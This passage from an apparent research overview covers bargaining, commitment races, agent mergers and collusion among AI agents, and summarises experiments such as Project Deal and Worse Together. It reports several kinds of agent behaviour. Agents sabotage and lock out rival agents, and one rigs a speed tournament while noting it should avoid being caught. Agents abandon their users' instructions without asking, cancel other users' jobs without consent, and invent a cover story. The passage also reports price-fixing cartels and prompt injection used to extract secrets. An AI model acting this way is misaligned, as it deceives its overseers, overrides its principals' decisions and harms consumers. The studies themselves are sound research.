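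B could also agree to limit its own growth. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, which gave the rivals less reason to attack. Two AI developers could agree to cap the computing power they use, if each could check the other's data centres.

The prize itself can shift power between the sides. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. Computing power could be a prize of this kind, since whoever gets it can run more or better agents. However, Fearon notes that this problem leads to war only if the sides can't trade the prize in small enough pieces. Computing power is easier to hand over a little at a time than an island is.

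A large advantage to striking first can also rule out a deal. Suppose that A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first, and B would win with probability 0.55 if it attacked first. A then needs at least 65 to prefer peace to a surprise attack, and B needs at least 45. No division of 100 can satisfy both, because together they need 110. Repeated dealings don't help if a surprise attack can eliminate the other side, because nobody would be left to retaliate. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often caused a war by itself, but it narrows the range of deals both sides would accept when there are other obstacles to agreement. If AI makes computer networks easier to attack than to defend, agents on those networks may have more reason to strike first.

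Keeping the peace also costs money. If each side must spend 2 a year on defences to deter the other, it will have spent 12 after six years, more than the 10 it would have lost by fighting. Powell shows that states may prefer war for this reason. AI may be able to provide cheap and reliable monitoring, which would let both sides spend less on defence.

### Prizes that cannot be divided

Some prizes can't be split. Only one firm can own a web address, and only one prince can be king. Suppose A and B both want such a prize, worth 100, and A has a 0.6 chance of winning a fight for it. Each would lose 10 by fighting, so A expects 50 from a fight and B expects 30. If either gets the prize without a fight, the other gets nothing and would rather fight.

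Money usually solves this problem. A can take the prize and pay B 40, which leaves both better off than a fight would. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Agents that can pay automatically should find such deals easier than governments do, since voters may object to selling territory.

If neither side can pay, they can draw lots. A lottery that A wins with probability 0.6 is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is again 10 more for each than a fight. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Clifton describes a version in which two countries run a war simulation they both trust, and the simulated winner takes the territory.

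A simulation could help even when the sides disagree about the odds. If each side expects to win a real war with probability 0.65, and expects the simulation to give it the same odds, it values the simulation at 65 and the war at 55. But each side would want to exaggerate its own strength in the figures it supplied, so someone would have to verify them.

A lottery also has to be binding. B prefers the lottery to a fight before the draw, but if B loses, it has nothing and could still expect 30 from fighting. Powell therefore argues that indivisible prizes don't cause wars by themselves. There is always a lottery that both sides would prefer to war, and the difficulty is making the loser accept the result. If a neutral party holds the web address and transfers it automatically to the winner, the loser's agent can't refuse.

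### The race to commit first

Binding commitments would solve several of these problems, but they also make threats more effective. In an example from Clifton, one agent can threaten to harm another unless it hands something over. The target's payoff comes first:

| | Threat | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Target gives in** | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Target refuses** | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the target refuses, the threatener loses 2 and gains nothing by carrying out the threat. A target that knows this will refuse, so there is no point in making the threat. But if the threatener can bind itself to carry out the threat, the target loses 10 by refusing and only 5 by giving in, so it gives in. An agent that can make a binding promise to deliver a bicycle can probably also make a binding threat.

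The target can protect itself by committing never to give in. If the threatener learns of this before making its own commitment, it does best to leave the target alone. Whoever commits first therefore gets its way. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, unless the other driver has just done the same, in which case they crash.

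Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that AI systems could rush into dangerous commitments before thinking them through, because each gains by committing while the others can still adapt. All of them would be better off if they learned more first. The problem affects agents that care only about the consequences of their actions. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will give in to a credible threat unless it has a reputation to protect.

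Even agents that aren't greedy can end up fighting if they have different standards of fairness. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing anyone who makes unfair demands. One judges fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain.

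Suppose A and B must agree on how to share 100 units of computing time or get nothing, and A can use at most 60. The Nash solution gives each side 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 37.5 and B 62.5, so that each gets 62.5 per cent of the most it could use. Suppose also that A follows the Nash solution and B follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If A has committed to punish any demand by B for more than 50, and B has committed to punish any demand by A for more than 37.5, they will fight, each believing that its own demand is fair and the other's is not.

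Threats and costly fights may be more common among AI systems than among people. Kokotajlo argues that they are fairly rare among people because people find it hard to bind themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, but she couldn't commit to it. An AI system might be able to commit to a threat by changing its own code. It might also be harder to retaliate against than a person, and less deterred by damage to its reputation.

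Another objection is that a highly capable system would see the danger and avoid it. But the pressure to commit early could lead a system to act before it had become that capable. Kokotajlo says he is not certain the problem is a big one. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally defended its title's claim about artificial superintelligence (ASI). Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and fell back on the narrower claim that the proposed method could stop a conflict from becoming a disaster if the two sides' demands overlapped only slightly.

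Clifton points out that transparency could make commitment races either better or worse. Two countries that watch each other closely can each see the other preparing a dangerous commitment and respond before it is final. But transparency can also encourage such commitments. In a game of chicken, a driver has no reason to throw out the steering wheel unless the other driver can see it. AI systems may be worse than people at showing that they mean what they say, because they lack evolved signals such as visible anger.

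Clifton suggests that agents make more careful commitments. Suppose two agents can each commit to demanding everything. If only one commits, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If neither commits, both get 0, and if both commit, both lose 10. In one equilibrium, each commits 10 per cent of the time, so both commit in 1 per cent of cases, and each has an expected payoff of −0.1. Each could instead commit to fight only if the other refuses a particular compromise. If both have the same compromise in mind, and it is worth more than −0.1 to each, both do better and neither has to carry out its threat. This fails if they have different compromises in mind, as Kokotajlo's two systems do. Agents could make the approach more robust by committing to a bargaining procedure, such as taking turns to make offers, rather than to a particular result.

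Another idea is to make every commitment binding only after a fixed period, so that each side could see the other's commitment and withdraw its own. This might only start a new race over who withdraws last, so the rules for withdrawing would matter.

Clifton also discusses surrogate goals, which aim to make threats harmless rather than prevent them. The target's agent treats something worthless as if it were valuable. For example, an agent that protects a company's database could act as though losing a spare copy would be as bad as losing the original. If the copy is slightly easier to attack, a blackmailer will threaten that instead. The agent gives in as often as it would have before, but if it refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat, the company loses only the copy. Like the safe Pareto improvements described earlier, this works only if the agent bargains as it would have without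 the change. The blackmailer must also believe that the agent really cares about the copy.

### Two agents become one

Agents that can't rely on each other's promises have the more drastic option of merging. In *trade or merge?*, a post to a mailing list about AI, Dai (2008) compares two companies with two AIs that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to haggle, enforce contracts and accept that each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge instead, they have to keep a larger organisation's staff working towards its goals.

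Dai suggests that two AIs could avoid this last problem by building a third AI and transferring everything they own to it. The new AI would pursue a weighted average of their utility functions, which are numerical scores for how good each outcome is. Each AI would need to check only once, during construction, that the new AI had the agreed goals. Dai thinks this would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

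In practice, the two agents might negotiate a design for the merged agent, build it somewhere both can watch, hand over their resources in small steps so that neither gains much by backing out partway, and then shut themselves down. In the earlier example, where B was about to get stronger, the merged agent could give A's principal 120 over two years and B's principal 80. There would be no separate B agent to break the deal next year, but B's principal would also have to be unable to take the resources back.

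If merging is as easy as this suggests, all the AIs in a society might eventually merge into one. Dai adds that agents unable to merge could instead each adopt the same weighted average of their goals, with a trusted third party checking that they did. That process might stop when two groups remained, because no third party would be left to check them.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) examines what a jointly owned machine should do, whether its owners are two countries, two companies or a couple with a household robot. If the owners can't agree on how to share one machine, they may build two that compete, and countries may end up in an arms race.

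Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. The robot multiplies Alice's value by one weight and Bob's by another, where the weights sum to 1, and chooses the division with the highest total. If the weights are 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob, giving Alice the whole cake scores 18, giving it to Bob scores 12, and splitting it in half scores 20. So the robot splits the cake in half, although the weights are unequal. Alice gets the whole cake only if her weight is above 2/3.

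A robot with fixed weights can miss a better deal if Alice and Bob have different beliefs. Suppose Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. They could agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. The whole cake is worth 30 to each of them, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this deal, compared with 20 from splitting the cake. Critch proves that any robot with fixed weights gives at least one of them a lower expected score than this deal does.

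To reach the Pareto frontier, the robot must judge how well an action serves each owner by that owner's own beliefs. After each observation, it must also multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner had given to the observation. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights of 0.5 and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice's weight is now nine times Bob's, so the robot gives her the whole cake.

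The machine gradually gives more weight to the goals of whoever predicts better. Suppose ten events happen, and Alice had given each a 60 per cent chance while Bob had given each 50 per cent. Alice's share of the weight rises from a half to about 86 per cent. If the owners have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the result is the fixed weighted sum that the economist John Harsanyi recommended. In 2008 Dai proposed averaging the two sides' beliefs and goals separately. With equal weights, that would make the robot split the cake and miss the better deal.

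Bob accepts the arrangement because he expects to win. Once the cake looks red, he wants to back out, but he no longer controls the robot. Over time, an owner who understands the world poorly could lose nearly all influence over a machine that both owners agreed to build. Critch doesn't claim that the rule is fair; a machine that always serves Alice and ignores Bob is also on the Pareto frontier.

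Merging doesn't remove the need to bargain, because the two sides still have to agree on the starting weights. Alice can push for a higher weight by exaggerating how well she would do without Bob, just as a state exaggerates its strength. She may also gain by misreporting her beliefs. Critch's result assumes that the two sides know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He leaves how to get them to report those beliefs honestly to future work.

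Merging may also be harder for agents that people can correct. Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) argues that an AI that lets its owner shut it down or change it could not easily merge with one that doesn't. One side would object whether or not the merged agent accepted the owner's corrections. If merging gives agents a large advantage, those that accept correction could lose out to those that can merge freely.

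A more basic objection is that today's AI models have no explicit utility functions to merge. Nobody can extract a score for every outcome from each of two language models and average them. Clifton accepts that such systems may follow a mix of rules of thumb that no utility function captures well.

One reply is that a merger could start with the principals instead of the models. Two principals could negotiate over the instructions, training data and tests for a new agent, much as two companies negotiate a joint venture, without writing down a utility function. Critch proves that any policy on the Pareto frontier acts as if it were maximising some weighted sum of the principals' utilities, whether or not anyone chose the weights. But the result assumes that the principals' preferences are consistent enough to be written as utility functions, and people's preferences often aren't.

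Another reply is that agents can get some of the benefits without merging completely. They could start by sharing a budget or a single negotiator, and merge further as their abilities improved. The remaining obstacle is verification. Dai's plan requires each side to confirm that the new agent has the agreed goals, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably for a large neural network. Two principals that trained the agent together could watch the whole process, but a model can learn something different from what its training data were meant to teach.

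## What do today's agents do when they bargain and share resources for different people?

Today's agents bargain fairly well in pairs, but groups of them often manage a shared resource worse than one agent working for everybody. What people get also depends on which model represents them, often more than on the instructions they give it.

### An office market run by agents

Most economic experiments on bargaining between AI agents use imaginary goods, but Project Deal used real ones. More than 500 items were listed, including a folding bicycle. Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco for the project and gave each a budget of $100. In December 2025 the company's model, Claude, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how they wanted their agent to behave. The answers became the agent's instructions.

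The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting their principals. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people later met to hand over the goods. In a survey, participants rated individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the scores were around 4. Of the participants, 46 per cent said they would pay for a service like this.

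The agents would have avoided some of the mistakes by asking their principals a question. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one they already owned. Another, while arranging a day out with a dog, made up a story about having been busy moving house.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and honoured the deals from only one run. In two of the runs, including the one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Nobody knew how the runs differed until the end.

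One bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the owner and for $38 when Haiku did. Across the 161 items that sold in at least two runs, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more for the same item on average, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large given that the median price was $12. In the two mixed runs, people also completed about two more deals when they had Opus.

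Better prices for Opus's principals came at other people's expense and added nothing to the market's total gains. The extra deals may have increased those gains, unless they only took buyers from other sellers. Anthropic points out that the price estimates cover only completed sales. The estimates may overstate Opus's haggling skill if part of its advantage came from spotting better opportunities.

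People with the weaker model did not notice that they were doing worse. On average, participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's deals 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Those 28 people could at least compare several outcomes. An ordinary customer sees only one and can't know that another agent would have sold the bicycle for $27 more. That makes it hard for customers to reward the better agent.

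### Good traders that knew too little

A second market tested how well agents understood the people they were trading for. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to swap the book for another. Each person also ranked ten books so the researchers could compare that ranking with the one the person's agent would have made.

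The agents put 61 per cent of pairs of books in the same order as their principals. With ten books, that is about 27 of 45 pairs, compared with 22 or 23 from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though the agents still got nearly two in five pairs wrong.

According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their principals. Even a loyal agent that bargains well can therefore buy the wrong book. Interviewing principals for longer might help more than improving the agents' bargaining strategy.

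The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, how well agents negotiated depended more on the model than on the instructions.

### Does it pay to be tough?

Some participants in Project Deal asked their agents to be friendly, since they would be dealing with colleagues, while others wanted them to start with very low offers and bargain hard. Anthropic found no significant benefit from aggressive instructions. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and most of the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for this. Aggressive buyers paid no less than other buyers.

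凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news article based on a Financial Times report, says that agents told to be tough and unsparing did slightly better in the book market. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that ranked lower on their lists so that every agent could bring one home. These agents served their principals well if the principals wanted everyone to get a book, but otherwise they were giving away what belonged to their principals.

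The largest test of bargaining styles is a competition run by MIT researchers, in which entrants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for agents that then negotiated with one another. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports more than 180,000 negotiations. Warmer agents tended to do better, although many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to win. Aggressive agents sometimes got excellent terms when they reached a deal, but they more often failed to reach one.

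The bicycle shows how this can happen. Suppose the owner will accept no less than $40. A mild agent that always sells it for $65 gains the owner $25. A tough agent that sells for $80 gains the owner $40, but only when there is a sale, so it has to close more than 62.5 per cent of its deals to beat the mild agent. If it sells only half the time, the owner gains $20 on average and the buyers lose out as well.

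Warmer agents tended to do better in the competition, but this doesn't show that warmth caused their success. Entrants who made their agents polite may also have written better instructions in other ways. Still, the result fits the theory of delegation, in which an aggressive agent profits only if the other side backs down.

It is not entirely clear why instructions mattered a lot at MIT but little in Project Deal. One likely reason is that MIT entrants wrote their instructions to win, whereas Anthropic's employees mostly described a style in a brief interview. A seller's agent in Project Deal could also look for another buyer after a failed negotiation, so stubbornness may have done it less harm.

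Some entrants at MIT tried methods that would not work on a person, such as prompt injection, in which one agent sends text designed to make the other treat it as an instruction from its own principal. 凤凰网 describes an agent that tried this to make its opponent reveal private information. If the buyer's agent could extract the $40 figure this way, the owner would not get a good price, however charming the owner's agent was. MIT Sloan lists prompt injection among the tactics that can be highly effective between AI agents.

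Another comparison, from Yale, covers 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to establish which model performs best and why, but the university's announcement did not name the models or the winner.

### Three agents and one codebase

Two agents bargaining over a bicycle can walk away if they can't agree on a price. Anthropic tested how agents behave when they can't walk away, in an experiment based on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. The live system could end up in only one language, so at least two of the three instructions had to fail.

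The researchers ran the experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time. With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging each other. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the system and disguised their own code as a rival's. The agents had been given only a task, with no instruction to harm anyone.

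Each run ended in one of four ways: one agent won by force by taking away the others' access, all but one gave up, all three agreed on a truce, or the conflict went on until time ran out. Most runs with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, ended by force or ran out of time. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce.

In some runs that ended in a truce, a Mythos 5 agent had first locked the others out, then given them back their access. Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly and are not necessarily better at coordinating. The agents that reached a truce had usually worked out that the others were following conflicting instructions and meant no harm. Many apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the problem and asked a person to decide.

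In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents decided between the languages without asking anyone, by holding a tournament that compared how fast the software ran in each one. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. It also reminded itself not to be caught choosing a test for its own advantage. It won, and the other two abandoned their users' instructions and handed over the codebase.

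The tournament worked much like the lotteries that can settle disputes over a prize that can't be divided, except that the losers accepted the result without being forced to. All three users may have been better off with the tournament if the alternative was four hours of sabotage.

But none of the users had agreed to it. The user who wanted TypeScript may have chosen it because their colleagues could read it, which a speed test doesn't measure. The agents cooperated by setting aside decisions that belonged to their principals. Stopping to ask would also have avoided the fight, and would have left the choice with the people who had to live with the result. But asking takes time, and people who delegate a four-hour job may not be there to answer.

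### Sharing a budget, a calendar or a dinner order

The agents that flooded the job queue in Anthropic's earlier experiment could not communicate. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how much letting agents talk helps when each one works for a different person.

An earlier study, GovSim (Piatti and colleagues, 2024), tested whether agents would use a common resource sustainably. It scored payoffs in a game, whereas Paliskara and colleagues asked whether people would get their work done, their appointments booked or their dinner ordered. It is no longer far-fetched for different people's agents to share resources. Paliskara and colleagues mention a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents add to one group order, and an OpenAI product that gives each team member their own agent in a shared space.

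The study covers 77 scenarios in four settings:

- Between four and 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs.
- Four programmers want their changes included in a software release, but there isn't time to test them all.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a clinic that is already full, so the clinic has to move someone else's routine appointment.
- Groups share a food order with a spending limit, or split the cost of somewhere to stay.

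The researchers compared teams in which each person had their own agent with a single agent that saw everyone's requests. The figures below are for two Claude models, and the agents in the teams could message each other. Each figure is the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible, except for the clinic, where it is the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

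| | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| **Software release** | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| **Clinic** | 70.5 | 84.3 | 65.3 | 74.2 |

In the fourth setting, one person in each group made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

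With the computing budget, the separate agents did badly more often because they did nothing than because they took too much for their own principals, as theory might have predicted they would. No agent was responsible for deciding which jobs came first. In teams of four, 66 per cent of Sonnet 5 agents took some action during the night, compared with 10 per cent in teams of 16. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the figure fell from 82 to 25 per cent. Larger teams also started later and spent more of the budget on jobs that never finished.

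Some agents took charge by cancelling or cutting back other users' jobs without consent. Agents based on OpenAI's models and on Alibaba's Qwen did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Sonnet 5 agents did it 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than other runs of the same scenario. The study's main score is the total value of finished work, which doesn't show how the users whose jobs were cancelled or cut back fared. Opus 5 spread the results more evenly among users than Sonnet 5 or the OpenAI models did.

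The researchers gave the Claude teams a leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own whose task was to direct the others towards the greatest total value. Every version of this arrangement beat the teams without a leader. When the leader was also told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent, but the largest teams did not.

The programmers' agents had a similar problem with a simpler solution. On their own, they rarely put the most valuable changes first. When the researchers gave them the release manager's order of priority and had a leader drop the last change, the teams achieved 97 per cent of the possible value. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the priority list alone, which suggests they could already follow a sensible order but had not established one among themselves.

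The clinic's agents struggled partly because the facts about a case were split between them. In half of the scenarios, the facts that made a case urgent arrived over several calls, perhaps from a patient and then a relative. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 92.6 per cent of these cases when one agent took every call, but in only 56.9 per cent when each caller had a separate agent. When each patient gave all the facts in a single call, the difference between the two arrangements was four percentage points.

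In 80 per cent of the scattered cases where Opus 5 missed an urgent patient's deadline, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end, but the agents failed to act on them. When Opus 5 agents failed, they often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 agents more often offered a place on a waiting list, advice on self-care or a referral to the emergency department.

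Messaging did not always help. Opus 5 teams whose agents could not message each other succeeded in 81 per cent of clinic cases, compared with 69.5 per cent for teams whose agents could. The agents without messaging still had shared patient notes, which may have been a better way to pass on important information. But when Opus 5 teams shared the computing budget, they achieved 7 per cent of the possible value without messages, compared with 30 per cent with them.

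Clear instructions made a large difference at the clinic. The researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, to act on information from other callers and to finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate rose to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5, well above what a single agent had achieved, though a single agent might also improve with such instructions. For group food orders, Paliskara and colleagues prevented agents from placing an order until they had read their messages, which fixed more of the failed orders than trying again did.

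Some of the loss would occur even if the agents had the same principal, because agents that split a job have to find out what the others know and intend to do. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together on code perform worse than one alone. The comparison with a single agent therefore measures the combined effect of divided information and different principals.

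A single agent also isn't always an option. People in one research group may be happy to let one agent see all their requests and choose among them. But the bicycle's owner would not reveal the $40 figure to an agent that also worked for the buyer, unless the owner trusted that agent not to use it for the buyer. For rivals, a leader with limited powers or a rule that the platform imposes is more realistic.

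### What people want from a negotiating agent

The owner of the bicycle wants a good price, but may also want to stay on good terms with the buyer. One participant in Anthropic's market said it was important to seem nice because the others were co-workers. Such wishes are hard to express as a price limit, and human representatives have long had to balance them against getting a good price.

Anthropic has asked law firms about their own practice to learn how a machine can be loyal to its client without disregarding the other side's interests, according to *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of a Financial Times report. 凤凰网 reports that the company has also been working on norms for negotiations between models, and is considering how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of the other agent. Anthropic declined to comment. The uses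 under consideration include haggling over prices, settling disputes with customer service and negotiating pay.

Lawyers are a useful but imperfect model for agents, which can follow lawyers' rules but don't face the penalties that help keep lawyers to them. A lawyer who deceives the other side can lose their reputation or licence, and clients can complain to a court or a professional body. Anthropic notes that today's agents have no reputation to lose when they enter a market, and that there is no court to appeal to.

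The agents in Project Deal never checked with their users, and Anthropic says it doesn't think people should use agents this way in practice. But an agent that asked about every offer might save its user little effort. It would make sense for agents to ask before doing anything expensive or hard to reverse, such as buying a snowboard or giving up the user's choice of programming language.

Anthropic has explored the idea of a document, signed by the user, that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The user could point to it if the agent went too far. Showing part of it to the other side could also make the agent's promises more credible, as long as the agent could not exceed its authority.

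Deciding how suspicious an agent should be is harder, because both trust and distrust can do harm. In one of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four others. One of the four sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent about this, but it could have caught the liar by comparing reports. As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 per cent.

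In another experiment, agents did worse if they trusted each other too little. Groups of four had to choose the better of two options, for example when hiring someone or buying a property. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but the agents' private facts, taken together, favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

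Making agents more suspicious in general would therefore fix the first problem and worsen the second. People rely on outside help, such as reviews and escrow services, so they don't have to judge a stranger's honesty from the conversation alone.

Principals also want an agent that is at least as good as the other side's. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the study of the MIT competition, told the Financial Times that capable models could give expert bargaining to people who have no time to learn it and no money to hire a negotiator. She added that they could widen existing inequalities if the best agents mostly serve those with the most resources, 凤凰网 reports. Project Deal assigned the weaker model by chance, but in a real market price would often determine who got it.

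### When the other agent is not a copy

Many of these experiments use copies of one model, but real markets will include models from different developers. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to behave in more varied ways, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be versions of Claude.

When every agent is a copy of the same model, a market can look fairer than it would be with different models. The run of Project Deal that counted used only Opus, so no participant had a weaker model than anyone else. The disadvantage of a weaker model appeared only in the mixed runs, where Anthropic found that the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents. Part of this gap may reflect different goods, but the comparison of identical items also showed a disadvantage for the weaker model. The mixed runs included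 only two models, both from one company.

Agents may also reach a truce more easily with copies of themselves. A truce over the codebase required all three agents to agree, so a single agent that kept fighting could prevent it. The 98 per cent figure for Mythos 5 comes from groups where every agent was inclined to stop. We can infer little from it about what would happen if one of the three were Opus 4.6, which often kept fighting. A Mythos 5 agent might persuade it to stop, lock it out or give way.

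The same goes for the computing budget. Opus 5 agents never cancelled anyone else's job, but the tests did not mix them with the GPT and Qwen agents, which cancelled others' jobs several times a night. Restraint that works well among copies of one model can hurt a principal when others use different models. In a mixed group, an Opus 5 agent might leave its user with nothing, or it might start to retaliate.

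In other cases, using copies of one model makes the results look worse. Agents that all defect at once or flood the same queue do so partly because copies tend to make the same choices. A more varied group might spread out without any agreement. Counting on this would be a mistake, since a few popular models could still supply most of the agents in a market.

Findings about how a single agent behaves should carry over better than findings about group outcomes. An agent that delays an urgent patient or misjudges its principal's taste in books will probably do so whoever it is dealing with, but whether a conflict ends in a truce depends on everyone involved.

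The MIT competition comes closer to a mixed market in one respect, because strangers wrote the instructions and each wanted to win. Agents there tried to trick one another into revealing secrets. In Anthropic's office market, by contrast, colleagues spent money the company had given them, and Anthropic says it did not try to make the market especially competitive. It warns that firms with more at stake may learn to write listings that manipulate agents, much as online shops learned to compete for people's attention. An agent that bargains well with honest copies of itself may have had no practice in resisting such manipulation.

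## When do agents collude, and who pays for it?

Agents collude when they can gain together at someone else's expense and each can tell whether the others are keeping to the deal. Their collusion harms either outsiders, such as customers, or the agents' own principals.

The agents of two bicycle sellers agreed not to go below $85, and the pact served both sellers. An agent that cares only about its principal's profit has no reason of its own to refuse such a deal. A company that tells its agent to make as much money as possible may therefore get price-fixing without having asked for it.

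### Why price-fixing gets harder with more sellers

Suppose several agents sell the same product, which costs each of them $10, and 100 customers a week will pay up to $16 for it. If every agent charges $16, they split a weekly profit of $600. With three agents, that is $200 each. An agent that drops its price to $15.99 wins all the customers and makes $599 that week, but the others then cut their prices too, until none of them makes a profit.

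Let δ again be the weight that an agent gives to next week's payoff relative to this week's. Keeping to the high price is worth 200/(1 − δ), and undercutting is worth about 600, once. Keeping to it pays if δ is at least 2/3. With *n* agents, each gets only 1/*n* of the profit by staying in line but could take nearly all of it by undercutting, so the condition becomes

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Two sellers need a δ of at least 1/2, and eight need at least 7/8.

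Software can raise this limit by reacting quickly. Suppose the market has a 20 per cent chance of disappearing each year. If sellers change their prices once a year, δ is 0.8, and at most five of them can sustain collusion. If they change prices every week, δ is about 0.9957 per week, and in theory more than 200 could sustain it.

Real cartels face obstacles that the formula leaves out. A large group finds it harder to agree on a price or to notice who has cut theirs, and high profits attract newcomers. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) write in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that collusion is easier when a few parties meet repeatedly, can observe and punish each other, face little outside scrutiny, and are protected by high barriers to entry.

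### From pricing software to agents that talk

Pricing software can learn to collude without being told to. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues published simulations of Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices and gradually favours the most profitable. The programs couldn't communicate, yet they systematically learned to charge more than the competitive price. They kept prices up by answering any cut with a temporary price war. However, *Institutional AI* cites work by Abada and Lambin (2023) suggesting that some programs charge high prices because they haven't explored enough alternatives, which only looks like collusion.

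Q-learning programs need a long period of trial and error, which would be expensive in a real market. Language models can skip most of it. In 2024, Sara Fish and colleagues found that pricing agents based on language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Seemingly innocent changes to the wording of the agents' instructions greatly affected how far prices rose above that level.

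In August 2026, Anthropic tested larger groups of three to eight agents. The agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

When the researchers then removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Identical prices alone do not prove collusion, since fierce competition would also push identical sellers to a single price just above cost. Anthropic still counts the matching as collusion and links it to the agents' similarity, which can make competition disappear.

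Having more sellers therefore protects less against collusion than one might expect from the formula. Eight agents can meet the threshold of 7/8 if they expect many more rounds and see every price cut immediately.

Besides fixing prices, sellers can collude by taking turns or dividing up a market. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes a simulated auction in which one seller proposed minimum prices and insisted on a strict rotation to keep them high. Lin and colleagues (2024) found that firms run by language models divided a market by specialising in different products, although they could not communicate with each other. Customers' own agents may also be a weak point. *Institutional AI* describes work by Affonso (2026) in which a platform and its sellers independently learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, which harms consumers even though the firms have no agreement.

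### Cartels among vending machines

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on the money in its bank account at the end. In the Arena version, models from different developers compete by running machines at the same location. According to the technology site Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in Arena in early 2026 and got the price of bottled water up to $3.

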